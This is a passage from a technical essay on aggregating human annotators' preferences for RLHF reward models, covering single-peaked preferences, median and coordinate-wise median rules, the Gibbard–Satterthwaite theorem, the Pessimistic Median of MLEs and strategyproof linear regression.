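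The share of people to remove is probably the most useful measure for a developer, because it limits how badly the median can do in a majority vote. Suppose a share v of users have preferences that aren't single-peaked on the chosen order. At least half of users have peaks at or below the users' median, and except for those whose preferences aren't single-peaked, they all prefer the median to any option above it. The same argument applies to options below the median. The median therefore gets at least 50% − v of the vote against any other option. If v is 10%, it gets at least 40%. In the example where 80% of users rank hedge last, v is 80%, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

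A group's preferences can also be nearly single-peaked simply because its members agree. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) measured how far each election in a large real-world collection was from being single-peaked. The elections that could be made single-peaked by removing at most 6 candidates or at most 19 voters had, on average, fewer than two different first choices. A developer should therefore check how many different peaks the annotators have. If they all share one, the test provides little evidence of how they would behave when they disagree.

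### Why a small panel can pass when the users would fail

If 10% of users rank the middle option last, a panel of five random users includes none of them 59% of the time. The last column of the table gives the largest share of users who could rank the middle option last and still have a 5% chance of being absent from the panel.

| Random annotators | Chance of missing a 10% group | Largest share with a 5% chance of being missed |
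|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 21 | 11% | 13% |
| 101 | Under 0.01% | 3% |
| 299 | Under 0.01% | 1% |

Five annotators all passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that the users' preferences are single-peaked. The panel sizes that gave good approximation ratios earlier are too small for this test, but it can use a separate, larger sample in which each person ranks only a few outputs.

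A panel that passes the test has no reason to misreport under the median rule, even if the users would fail it, but the outcome may then suit the users badly. If a developer has annotators discuss the scale before they report, this can widen the gap between the two groups, because the panel may come to see the options in one shared order while the users, who took no part, do not. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), empirical studies have found that deliberation sometimes makes preferences single-peaked. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean studied deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens answers questions before and after discussing an issue, and found that preferences moved closer to single-peakedness.

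### What preference data shows

No published study appears to have measured single-peakedness in a panel whose answers trained a reward model. Most datasets can't be used to test for it, because several identifiable people must have ranked the same three or more outputs. For InstructGPT, usually only one of the roughly 40 contractors judged each comparison. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training data for the image-scoring model HPSv2 has one annotator per comparison, and that the public data for ImageReward, another image-scoring model, doesn't show which annotator gave which ranking. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is hard to infer a person's full ranking from only a few comparisons.

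Majority cycles provide the closest evidence. Zhu and colleagues hired two groups of five professional designers. For each prompt, a designer compared four AI-generated designs in all six pairs, using one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony. There were 80 prompts for each criterion. The researchers also drew samples of the same size, five people and four items, from three older datasets:

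| Data | Share of samples with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Graphic designs, nine criteria | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Images from the four best generators in HPSv2's test data | 6.0% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

All nine rates for designs were below the random rate, four of them by a statistically significant margin. These rates are lower limits on how often the panels weren't single-peaked, so the true rates could be much higher.

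The low cycle rates don't establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the designers didn't belong to factions with incompatible tastes. If three of five people share one ranking and two share the opposite one, the three win every majority vote, so there are no cycles. A sharply divided panel can also have single-peaked preferences, like the one with peaks at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90.

In *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026), nine annotators ranked AI-generated videos for 394 requests. Their rankings produced a majority cycle for 7% of requests and a unique consensus winner for 58%. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because annotators could declare ties and the paper gives no rate for random rankings of the same kind.

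One of their examples shows that preferences can fail to be single-peaked even when there is a clear winner. Three annotators all ranked the consensus winner second. Their favourites were evidently all different, because a video that two of them put first would have won every majority vote. If preferences are single-peaked along a line, each person's second choice must be next to their first, and a video has at most two neighbours. So no order fits three people with different favourites and the same second choice.

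Tam and colleagues also found that people agree much more about bad outputs than about good ones. When at least one annotator had rejected one of two videos as unacceptable, pairs of annotators preferred the same video 83–85% of the time. When both videos were acceptable and free of defects, they agreed 57% of the time for videos made from text and 62% for those made from an image. Including bad outputs can make annotators' preferences look more orderly than they are, so a developer should run the test on outputs that everyone finds acceptable.

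Some people may like several options about equally. For 79.4% of the 107 prompts in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), at least two of the three annotators accepted more than one of the same responses, or different pairs of annotators accepted different responses, so at least one annotator must have accepted more than one. Annotators can still have a favourite among the responses they accept, so this doesn't show that they were indifferent. Indifference near the peak causes less trouble than a dislike of the middle. If an annotator likes every position from 20 to 40 equally, they can report any of them, and under the median rule they gain nothing by reporting a position outside that range.

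Results from other settings vary a lot. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that wins a majority vote against every other option. One always exists if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences on the same order. *BallotRank* (2026) found one in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections but only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service, though tied votes can also leave a small poll without one. In Chatbot Arena data, where people compare chatbots' responses, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 was a Condorcet winner among the models selected, but majority preferences didn't put all of those models in a consistent order.

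The CoVal data would allow a more direct test. Each participant ranked four responses per prompt, written by a model to reflect different points of view. A developer could try all 12 orders of the responses to each prompt and count the people whose rankings don't fit the best one. The developer would then have to check that the best orders follow the same scale across prompts. If the best order runs from caution to detail on one prompt and from formal to friendly on another, each prompt may pass separately, but there is no single scale on which to take a median.

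### When people can have any ranking

By the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, every deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship if people can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win.

Gibbard also proved a version for lotteries. Every strategyproof lottery amounts to choosing at random from a fixed set of rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ranking or only ever chooses between two fixed options. Random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of a randomly drawn person, is an example.

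Kleine Buening and colleagues used these theorems to show how much reward a strategyproof version of RLHF can lose. They turn any election into an RLHF problem:

1. There is one prompt, and each option in the election becomes a possible answer. Every answer has a feature of its own, so an annotator's weights are simply their rewards for the answers, and any ranking is possible.
2. Each annotator's favourite answer has a reward of 1, their second choice almost 1, and every other answer almost 0.
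3. If the training method is strategyproof, it gives a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, that rule is either a dictatorship or limited to two answers.
4. Suppose it is a dictatorship. The dictator ranks answer A first and answer B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The system gives answer A, which has an average reward of 1/k for k annotators. Answer B would have earned almost 1.
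5. Suppose instead that the rule can choose only two answers. If every annotator's top two are different from these, the average reward is close to zero.

The worst-case loss in average reward is therefore at least (k − 1)/k, and the rule can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. With five annotators, the average reward could be 0.2 when almost 1 was possible. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the developer knows everyone's reported preferences exactly. With rewards on this scale, a dictatorship guarantees the full 1/k, because the dictator's own reward of 1 always contributes 1/k to the average and the average can't exceed 1. No strategyproof rule can therefore guarantee more than a dictatorship does.

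For lotteries, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case in which each annotator has a different favourite and all share the same second choice. Their proof considers only mixtures of dictatorships and rules limited to two answers. Gibbard's theorem also allows another strategyproof rule, which draws an annotator at random and tosses a coin between their top two choices. In their example, this rule picks the shared answer half the time. The bound still holds if there are enough possible answers. We can show this by giving each annotator many favourites of almost equal value and putting the shared answer at a random place among them. One annotator's ranking then doesn't reveal which answer is shared, so a rule that uses only that ranking rarely picks it.

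### Why the median can do better on a line

Two features, rather than one for each answer, are enough to allow every ranking of three answers. Suppose refusing scores 1 for caution and 0 for information, a full answer scores 0 and 1, and hedging scores 0 on both. With linear rewards, an annotator's reward for refusing is their weight on caution, their reward for a full answer is their weight on information, and their reward for hedging is 0. Each weight can be positive or negative, and either can be larger, so all six rankings are possible. A weight of 1 on caution and 2 on information gives Cleo's ranking. If these are the only three answers available, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

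On a line, only four of the six rankings are single-peaked, so the theorem doesn't apply and rules other than dictatorships can be strategyproof. When the number of annotators is odd, the median is always some annotator's peak, but whose peak it is depends on everyone's reports. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a school of researchers who call that annotator a "dictator" on an interval, meaning that the annotator decides the outcome only while their peak lies within certain limits.

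The preferences in step 4 are single-peaked if A is at one end of the line, B is next to it, and everyone except the dictator likes answers less the further they are beyond B. The median of three or more annotators is then B, which is almost the best answer. The dictatorship causes the loss in that example, and a strategyproof rule has to be a dictatorship only because other rankings are also possible.

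Single-peaked preferences alone don't give the median its approximation ratio of 1, however. Suppose five annotators have these rewards:

| Annotators | Refuse | Hedge | Answer fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Two | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average of all five | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

All five annotators have single-peaked preferences and the median choice is to hedge, but a full answer has almost three times the average reward of hedging. In general, if each of k annotators' favourites has a reward of 1 and no reward is negative, the median guarantees only 2/(k + 1) of the best possible welfare. For five annotators that is a third, compared with a fifth for a dictatorship. For large panels, the median's guarantee is still only about twice that of a dictatorship.

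The ratio of 1 also requires everyone's dissatisfaction to increase in proportion to distance, and at the same rate. The annotator in the second row is almost indifferent between hedging and answering fully, so those two options would have to be close together. The two annotators in the third row would then be nearly as satisfied with hedging as with a full answer, and choosing the median would reduce their satisfaction only slightly.

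## Combining reward models that have many features

Real reward models score an answer on many features, such as how detailed it is, how many warnings it contains and how friendly it sounds. The simplest way to extend the median is to take it separately for each feature. This *coordinate-wise median* keeps some of the median's good properties, but with three or more features it can choose one outcome even when every annotator prefers the same alternative.

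### Ideal points and linear rewards

Theorists describe preferences over several features in two main ways. In the *ideal-point* model, each annotator has a favourite combination of features and likes other combinations less the further they are from it. For example, an annotator might want 70 for detail and 20 for warnings, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

With a linear reward, each annotator instead has a weight for every feature, and an answer's reward is the weighted sum of its features. If detail and warnings each range from −1 to 1, an annotator with weights of 2 and −0.5 likes (1, −1) best, which is the most detail and the fewest warnings possible. A linear reward is always highest on the boundary of what is feasible, because from any point inside the boundary, moving a little further in the direction of the weights increases the reward.

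A linear reward can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of detail unless the developer adds another feature. If someone's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the detail x and their peak p, their reward is −(x − p)² = 2px − x² − p², which is linear in the two features x and x². But the system can't change x without changing x², and features that can't vary independently cause problems for the median.

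### When lying pays

In the ideal-point model, an annotator's report on detail affects only the outcome's level of detail. As on a single line, a false report either leaves that level unchanged or moves it further from the annotator's peak. The coordinate-wise median is therefore strategyproof if each annotator always prefers an outcome closer to their peak on one feature when the other features stay the same.

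Some reasonable preferences don't meet this condition. Suppose an annotator's peak is (50, 50), where the first number is detail and the second is warnings, but they mainly want the level of warnings to match the level of detail. If the other two annotators report (80, 20) and (80, 90), the outcome is (80, 50), which has too few warnings for that much detail. The annotator can report 80 for warnings instead of 50, which moves the outcome to (80, 80), which they prefer.

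For linear rewards, the developer takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature and trains the system to maximise the resulting reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues base their rule on this idea and assume that the average feature values the system can achieve form a *hyperrectangle*, a box in which the developer can set each feature without affecting the others. With an odd number of annotators and no zero weights, the median weight on a feature is positive exactly when most annotators give it a positive weight. The rule then amounts to a majority vote on whether to maximise or minimise each feature, and no annotator gains by voting for the direction they dislike.

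Lying can pay if the feasible set isn't a box. Kleine Buening and colleagues use two possible answers, with features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), to show that annotators can manipulate methods that maximise their average reward or the reward of the worst-off annotator. The same two answers also defeat the median:

| Annotator | Weights | Reward for (1/2, 1/2) | Reward for (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
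| First | (2, 0.6) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Second | (1, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Third | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Median weights | (1, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The rule picks the first answer, although two of the three annotators prefer the second. If the first annotator reports a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.6 on the second feature, the median weights become (1, 0.2) and the rule picks the second answer.

A trade-off between features can rule out every deterministic strategyproof rule except dictatorship. Suppose one feature runs from brief to detailed and another from formal to friendly, and their squares can't add up to more than 1. Each person's favourite outcome is then on a circle, in the direction of their weights, and their reward falls as the outcome moves around the circle away from it. Gravin and Jia (2025) recall in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* that any strategyproof rule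 that can pick every point on a circle must be a dictatorship. A rule that maximises a combined linear reward always picks a point on the circle, so this result applies to it.

A developer can check how far its system is from the box assumption by asking whether it could raise each feature while holding the others fixed. It can merge two features that always rise and fall together, but merging doesn't solve the problem when features are only partly linked.

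### How much distance the coordinate-wise median adds

On a line, the median minimises people's total distance from the outcome, but with two features the coordinate-wise median may not. Suppose 50 annotators want full detail and no warnings, (100, 0), another 50 want no detail and full warnings, (0, 100), and one wants neither, (0, 0). Most annotators want no detail and most want no warnings, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which is 100 points from all but one of them. The point (50, 50) is about 71 points from everyone. The total distance from (0, 0) is about 1.40 times the total from (50, 50), and this ratio approaches √2, or about 1.41, as the two large groups grow.

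The result also depends on which features the developer uses to describe the answers. Replacing detail and warnings with their total and their difference describes the same answers but rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Most annotators want a total of 100, and the median difference is 0, so the outcome moves from (0, 0) to (50, 50). Both versions are strategyproof if people care about straight-line distance. A developer who picks features for convenience therefore also influences the outcome, and the features inside a trained neural network rarely have obvious axes.

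With two features, the coordinate-wise median has a worst-case approximation ratio of √2. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026) credit this bound to Meir in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost*. They note that Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a lower ratio with two features.

Until recently, the best bound for d features was that the coordinate-wise median's total straight-line distance is at most √d times the minimum, or 10 times the minimum with 100 features. The median minimises the total gap on each feature, so it also minimises the total gap summed across features. For any two points, the sum of the gaps is at least the straight-line distance and at most √d times it, which gives the bound.

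Gravin and Jia showed that the true ratio is much lower. They treated the search for the worst arrangement of peaks as an optimisation problem and solved it as the number of features grew without limit. For straight-line distance, the ratio is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, for any number of features, and they found examples that come arbitrarily close to this bound as the number of features grows. For the L_q norms, a wide family of other distance measures, the ratio is at most 3.

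Lotteries can sometimes do better. One picks a random rotation of the axes before taking medians. Another picks the mean of the peaks half of the time and a random annotator's peak the other half. The table gives their worst ratios for expected total straight-line distance with k annotators:

| Rule | Two features | Any number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.41 | At most 1.55 |
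| Median with randomly rotated axes | 4/π, or about 1.27 | At most 1.55 |
| Mean or random annotator | 2 − 2/k | 2 − 2/k |

Barak and, independently, Chan and colleagues proved the bound of 4/π. Barak also showed that random rotation can't bring the ratio much below 1.41 when there are many features, so rotation helps less as features are added.

Chan and colleagues also covered L_p norms, which give extra weight to people who are far from the outcome. With two features, the median's ratio is √2 for p between 1 and 2, and 2^(1 − 1/p) for larger p. The second formula is the same with one feature, so adding another doesn't worsen the guarantee for a developer who gives large distances that much weight. At p = 2, the lottery between the mean and a random annotator has a ratio of at most 1.21 for any number of features, compared with 1.41 for the median with two features.

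For maximum cost, lotteries lose almost all of their advantage as features are added. Choosing any one annotator's peak still gives a ratio of 2. On a line, the Left-Right-Middle lottery reduced this to 3/2. But Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026) proved in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* that with two features and a large panel, no strategyproof lottery can do better than about 1.61, and that this bound approaches 2 as the numbers of features and annotators grow.

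They also found a better lottery for exactly two annotators and two features. If the peaks are (0, 50) and (100, 50), it picks (50, 0) or (50, 100) with equal probability. Each is about 71 points from both annotators, a ratio of √2. Both annotators would prefer the midpoint, (50, 50), but the lottery never picks it. An annotator who exaggerates on the first feature makes both possible outcomes more extreme on the second, which removes the gain from lying. A developer using this rule would have to train a model that both annotators like less than an obvious compromise.

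### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the lowest total straight-line distance from people's peaks. On a line, it is the ordinary median. With more features, it suits a developer who cares about total distance, and unlike the coordinate-wise median, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But it isn't strategyproof, so annotators can manipulate it. The geometric median is deterministic, anonymous and efficient, and Gravin and Jia cite a theorem that the coordinate-wise median is the only such rule in the plane that is also strategyproof.

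For example, suppose three annotators have peaks at (30, 20), (70, 20) and (90, 60). The geometric median is about (69.2, 21.2), which is 44.0 points from the third annotator's peak. If this annotator reports (80, 80) instead, the median moves to about (63.3, 27.3), which is only 42.2 points from their true peak. They gain by misrepresenting the direction in which they differ from the others. Exaggerating wouldn't help, because with three people the geometric median doesn't change when one of them moves directly away from it. The coordinate-wise median of the true peaks is (70, 20), and the third annotator can't bring it any closer to their own peak.

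The gain here is under two points, and the annotator would need to know roughly what the others had reported. A developer who trusts its annotators might reasonably accept that risk to avoid a worst-case increase of 41% or 55% in total distance.

### What a random panel guarantees

The guarantee that a random panel gives for users who don't report extends to many features if a user's dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps on each feature. The users' total dissatisfaction is then the sum of the totals for each feature, and the bound for a line applies to each of those totals. With five random annotators, the expected total is at most 1.22 times the minimum, whatever the number of features.

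For straight-line distance, the comparison used for the √d bound gives a ratio of at most 1.22√d, which is about 1.73 for two features and 3.9 for ten. These limits are probably far too high, since the coordinate-wise median of all the users has a ratio of at most 1.55, and a large random panel's median on each feature is close to the median of all the users. Still, the limits mean that a small random panel gives users some guarantee when answers have several features.

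### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

For linear rewards, a developer usually has to estimate each annotator's weights from comparisons. If an annotator's true weight on a feature is slightly negative, the estimate may be positive by chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* to account for such errors. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the usual way to fit weights to comparisons. Suppose there are k annotators, d features and n comparisons per annotator.

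1. Fit a separate weight vector to each annotator's n comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Build a *confidence set* around each estimate, containing all the weight vectors that are reasonably consistent with that annotator's choices. Its width is proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted probability of error. The set is narrow for features on which the compared answers differed a lot, and wide for features on which they barely differed.
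3. Choose one weight vector from each annotator's set and take the coordinate-wise median. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
4. Find each policy's lowest reward over these possible medians, where a *policy* is a way for the system to answer prompts. Choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

Suppose three annotators' estimated weights on a feature are −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and each could be wrong by 0.3 in either direction. The median weight could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Since it could be negative or positive, moving the feature in either direction from 0 might reduce the reward, so the rule leaves it at 0. With nine times as many comparisons, the margins of error shrink to 0.1 and the median must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Every possible median is now positive, so the rule sets the feature to its maximum.

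If the developer knew the weights exactly and the feasible set were a box, this rule would be strategyproof. With estimated weights, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the most that annotator i can gain by lying is

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

or, ignoring the logarithm, on the order of κᵢ√(d/n). The factor κᵢ measures how poorly annotator i's comparisons cover the features that policies can vary. Let Σᵢ be the average, over the annotator's comparisons, of xxᵀ, where x is the difference between the two answers' features. If z is a policy's average feature vector, κᵢ is the largest value of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) over all policies.

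With a single feature between −1 and 1, κᵢ is 1 divided by the typical difference between the answers compared. If they typically differ by 0.1 instead of 1, κᵢ is 10 instead of 1, and the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. More features also raise κᵢ. If d features vary independently by about 1 between the answers, κᵢ is √d, so the bound is proportional to d/√n. With ten features, it takes 10,000 comparisons per annotator to bring d/√n down to 0.1, and the constant multiplying it could still be large. That constant grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, because an annotator with very strong preferences makes nearly the same choices as one whose preferences are twice as strong.

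The remaining incentive to lie is fairly harmless in this model. An annotator who slightly dislikes a feature has a reason to act as if they strongly disliked it, so that the developer doesn't conclude that they like it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration can't worsen their welfare bound. But their model assumes that an annotator picks one false weight vector and answers every comparison accordingly, so it doesn't cover someone who decides separately how to lie on each comparison.

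Their welfare bound limits the *suboptimality*, their name for the additive regret in the annotators' average reward. Again with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n) × κ*,

where κ* is the largest value of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) over the annotators when z comes from the best policy. Ignoring logarithms and κ*, this is on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term is meant to cover the difference between median and mean weights, and the second covers errors in estimating the weights.

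Doubling the number of annotators, k, reduces the first term but doubles the second. To keep the second term constant, each annotator must make four times as many comparisons, which is eight times as many in total. This may overstate how many comparisons are needed. The factor k appears because the proof replaces true weights with estimates one annotator at a time and adds up the errors. But if no annotator's estimated weight on a feature is off by more than some amount, the median isn't off by more than that amount either, however many annotators there are.

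The first term is harder to reduce because it is small only when annotators far outnumber features. With 40 annotators and ten features, √(d/k) is 0.5 before including the constant and the logarithm. A reward model with thousands of features would need many thousands of annotators to make this term small.

### A rule that reverses a unanimous preference

The Pessimistic Median can also choose a policy that is bad for everyone. Suppose three annotators have these weights on three features, each of which can be anywhere from −1 to 1:

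| Annotator | Weights | Reward for (1, 1, 1) | Reward for (−1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Second | (−0.1, 1, −0.1) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Third | (−0.1, −0.1, 1) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Median weights | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Each feature has one strong supporter and two mild opponents. The mild opponents win every vote, so the rule picks (−1, −1, −1), although all three annotators prefer (1, 1, 1). None of the problems discussed so far causes this result, because the feasible set is a box, the annotators are honest and the developer can know their weights exactly.

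This can't happen with only two features. If the number of annotators is odd and no weights are zero, more than half agree with the outcome on the first feature and more than half on the second. At least one person is in both majorities, so the outcome is that person's favourite policy. With three features, everyone can be in the minority on the feature they care about most. Something similar happens with ideal points. If three annotators have ideal points at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), but all three are closer to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) than to the median.

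The result gets worse as the negative weights get closer to zero. If the weights of −0.1 were −0.001, the rule would still pick (−1, −1, −1), which would give each annotator −0.998. The lowest reward any policy could give them is −1.002. The median therefore can't guarantee even 1/k of the best possible welfare, which a dictatorship does guarantee when everyone's favourite policy is worth the same and no reward is negative.

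Extra comparisons can also reduce welfare. If each weight could be wrong by 0.2, the possible medians for every feature would run from −0.3 to 0.1, and the Pessimistic Median would leave all three features at 0, giving a reward of 0. Once extra comparisons bring the margin of error below 0.1, every possible median is negative, so the rule no longer leaves the features at 0 and the reward drops to −0.8.

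A larger panel doesn't prevent the failure. Copying each annotator any number of times leaves the medians at −0.1. If the users are divided equally between the three types and the panel is drawn from them at random, their average reward is −0.27 with one annotator, −0.46 on average with five and −0.71 with 21, and it approaches −0.8 as the panel grows. Small panels do better because they sometimes have a majority of one type by chance, which gives at least one type of user the feature they care about.

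Changing the majority needed for each feature doesn't solve the problem. The developer could set a feature to 1 whenever at least a third of annotators want it, which would give (1, 1, 1) here and still be strategyproof. But if every weight had the opposite sign, two thirds of annotators would mildly want each feature and everyone would prefer (−1, −1, −1). To get both cases right, the rule would have to accept a feature that a third of annotators want and reject one that two thirds want.

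Averaging the weights gives 0.27 for each feature and so picks (1, 1, 1), but only if the annotators are honest. If the first annotator reports (1, −1, −1), the average weights on the other two features turn negative. The outcome becomes (1, −1, −1), which is worth 1.2 to that annotator instead of 0.8. If all three exaggerate in the same way and reports must be between −1 and 1, each average weight is −1/3 and the outcome is (−1, −1, −1). No annotator can then do better by changing only their own report. So strategic annotators can also reach the median's bad outcome under averaging.

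### What the welfare bound assumes about people's weights

This example seems to contradict the welfare bound, since copying the annotators makes √(d/k) as small as we like while the suboptimality stays at 1.6. Kleine Buening and colleagues state in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that their algorithm converges to the optimal policy as annotators and samples increase, under suitable coverage assumptions. The failure occurs even when the developer knows every weight exactly, so coverage isn't the problem.

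The first term is the problem, because it relies on the lemma that failed in the earlier example with skewed weights of −1 and 4. Here the mean weight on each feature is 0.27 and the median is −0.1, so a large panel's median and mean stay about 0.37 apart. The proof assumes only that annotators' weights are independent draws from a *sub-Gaussian* distribution, meaning that extreme values are at most about as common as in a normal distribution. Random draws from the three types meet this condition, because every weight is between −0.1 and 1.

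The proof fails for small distances from the mean. It bounds the share of people whose weight is more than t from the mean in one direction, then treats that share as well below a half. The sub-Gaussian condition ensures this only when t is large. In the example, two thirds of people have weights at least 0.3 below the mean. The √(d/k) rate requires the share in each direction to be below a half by an amount roughly proportional to t. So even if the median and mean of each weight are equal, enough people must also have weights close to that value.

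Normal distributions meet both requirements, but a symmetric distribution may not. If half of the users have a weight of 1.1 on a feature and half have −0.9, the distribution is symmetric around 0.1. A random panel with an odd number of annotators has a median of −0.9 half of the time, however large the panel is. The rule then minimises a feature whose average weight is positive, and loses about 0.2 compared with the best policy. A developer can look for this problem by comparing the median and mean of the annotators' estimated weights and checking whether many of the weights are near those two values. The results apply to users only if the panel represents them.

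### Fitting a model to scores

The unanimous reversal occurs because the rule combines weights, on which the annotators disagree, without using their agreement about whole answers. Suppose instead that the three annotators score four answers, with features (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All three give the first answer 0.8, while each of the others gets 1 from one annotator and −0.1 from the other two. The developer then fits one linear model that minimises the total absolute error over the 12 scores, breaking ties in favour of small weights. The fitted weights are about 0.27 each, so the model gives (1, 1, 1) a score of 0.8, as the annotators did.

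Fitting a model to scores is a regression problem, and researchers have studied versions that give people no reason to lie. In the standard version, each person reports one number for a case whose features everyone can see, and wants the model's prediction for that case to be as close as possible to the true number. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the fashion chain Zara, which used store managers' requests to predict demand. When popular items were scarce, many managers inflated their requests.

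Annotators can gain from this kind of exaggeration under ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared error, for the same reason as under the mean. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia proved that minimising the total absolute error is group strategyproof, given a suitable rule for breaking ties. Chen and colleagues extended the result to errors with different weights that are fixed in advance, and to models with a convex penalty, such as one that discourages large coefficients. If the model predicts the same number for every case, minimising absolute error gives the median, and phantoms are an example of a penalty. Some generalized medians don't carry over to regression. For example, always picking the 40th percentile is strategyproof on a line, but the corresponding regression method isn't.

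Strategyproofness makes the fit less accurate, as usually measured by squared error. Chen and colleagues proved that no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee less than twice the squared error of least squares, but the best guarantee then known grew with the number of people. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose squared error is at most d + 1 times that of least squares, where d is the number of coefficients, and proves that no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee less.

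The method minimises absolute error, weighting each report by the square root of its *leverage*. Leverage is how much the least-squares prediction for a case changes per unit change in the report about that case. Suppose a model with one coefficient, β, predicts βx for an answer with feature x. Three annotators score answers with x = 1 and report 0, and a fourth scores an answer with x = 2 and reports 2.

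| Method | β | Total squared error | Ratio to least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.57 | 1.71 | 1 |
| Absolute error, equal weights | 0 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Absolute error, leverage weights | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |

With equal weights, the ratio exceeds the guarantee of d + 1 = 2. The fourth report has four times the leverage of each other report, so the new method gives it twice the weight, which is enough to outvote the others on β. The general proof splits the squared error into two parts. The first part, which no linear model can remove, is at most the least-squares error. The leverage weights keep the second part within d times that error.

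A lottery can do much better if people's dissatisfaction is proportional to the prediction error. Huang and colleagues randomly draw about d/2 reports, half the number of coefficients, favouring sets with varied features. They make the model match those reports exactly, then use the remaining freedom to fit all the reports by least squares. If the lottery draws an annotator's report, a lie moves the prediction away from the truth by the full amount of the lie. Otherwise, a lie may move the prediction closer to the truth, but only by a fraction of that amount. Drawing this many reports makes the expected loss from lying at least as large as the expected gain.

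| Coefficients | Best deterministic ratio | Best ratio for a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

The lottery's ratio is 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up, so it is always below 2. But Huang and colleagues proved that no lottery can guarantee a ratio below d + 1 if people's dissatisfaction is the square of the prediction error. If dissatisfaction is proportional to any other positive power of the error, some lottery guarantees a ratio below d + 1. A developer can rarely be sure which power describes its annotators, but the deterministic method is strategyproof whichever power applies.

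These results assume that each person cares about the prediction for a single case, so they fit RLHF only loosely. Annotators usually judge many answers, and they may care most about answers they never see. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, study people who each score several cases and want a low average error over their own cases. For models with one coefficient, the best deterministic strategyproof method can have three times the lowest possible total absolute error. When each person scores one case and the model predicts a single number, the best such method always achieves the lowest possible error.

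The ratio of 3 comes from taking a median of medians. To predict a single number for every case, the method takes the median of each annotator's scores and then the median across annotators. Suppose just over half of the annotators score slightly more than half of their answers 0 and the rest 1, while the other annotators score every answer 1. The method predicts 0, although about three quarters of the scores are 1.

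Balkanski and Zhu show that a developer can reduce this loss with a good guess at the best model. For any γ greater than 0 and at most 2, their method has a ratio of 1 + γ if the guess is right and at most 1 + 4/γ if it is wrong. At γ = 0.5, these are 1.5 and 9. The guess can come from data on users who aren't on the panel, but both ratios measure error only on the annotators' own scores.

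## Alternatives to the median: a random annotator or a vote on each query

Taking the median feature by feature can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative, and annotators can manipulate it when features don't vary independently. Two other rules don't require outcomes to be ordered. A developer can pick one annotator at random and adopt that person's reward model, or let annotators vote on each query separately. Both rules can remove the incentive to lie, but neither accounts for how strongly people feel, so a minority with intense preferences can lose heavily.

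### Drawing one person

In a random dictatorship, the developer draws one annotator, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that person's favourite outcome. An annotator's report matters only if they are drawn, and in that case an honest report gets them their favourite. Lying therefore never helps, whatever their preferences are. Even Cleo, who ranks hedging last, has no reason to misreport.

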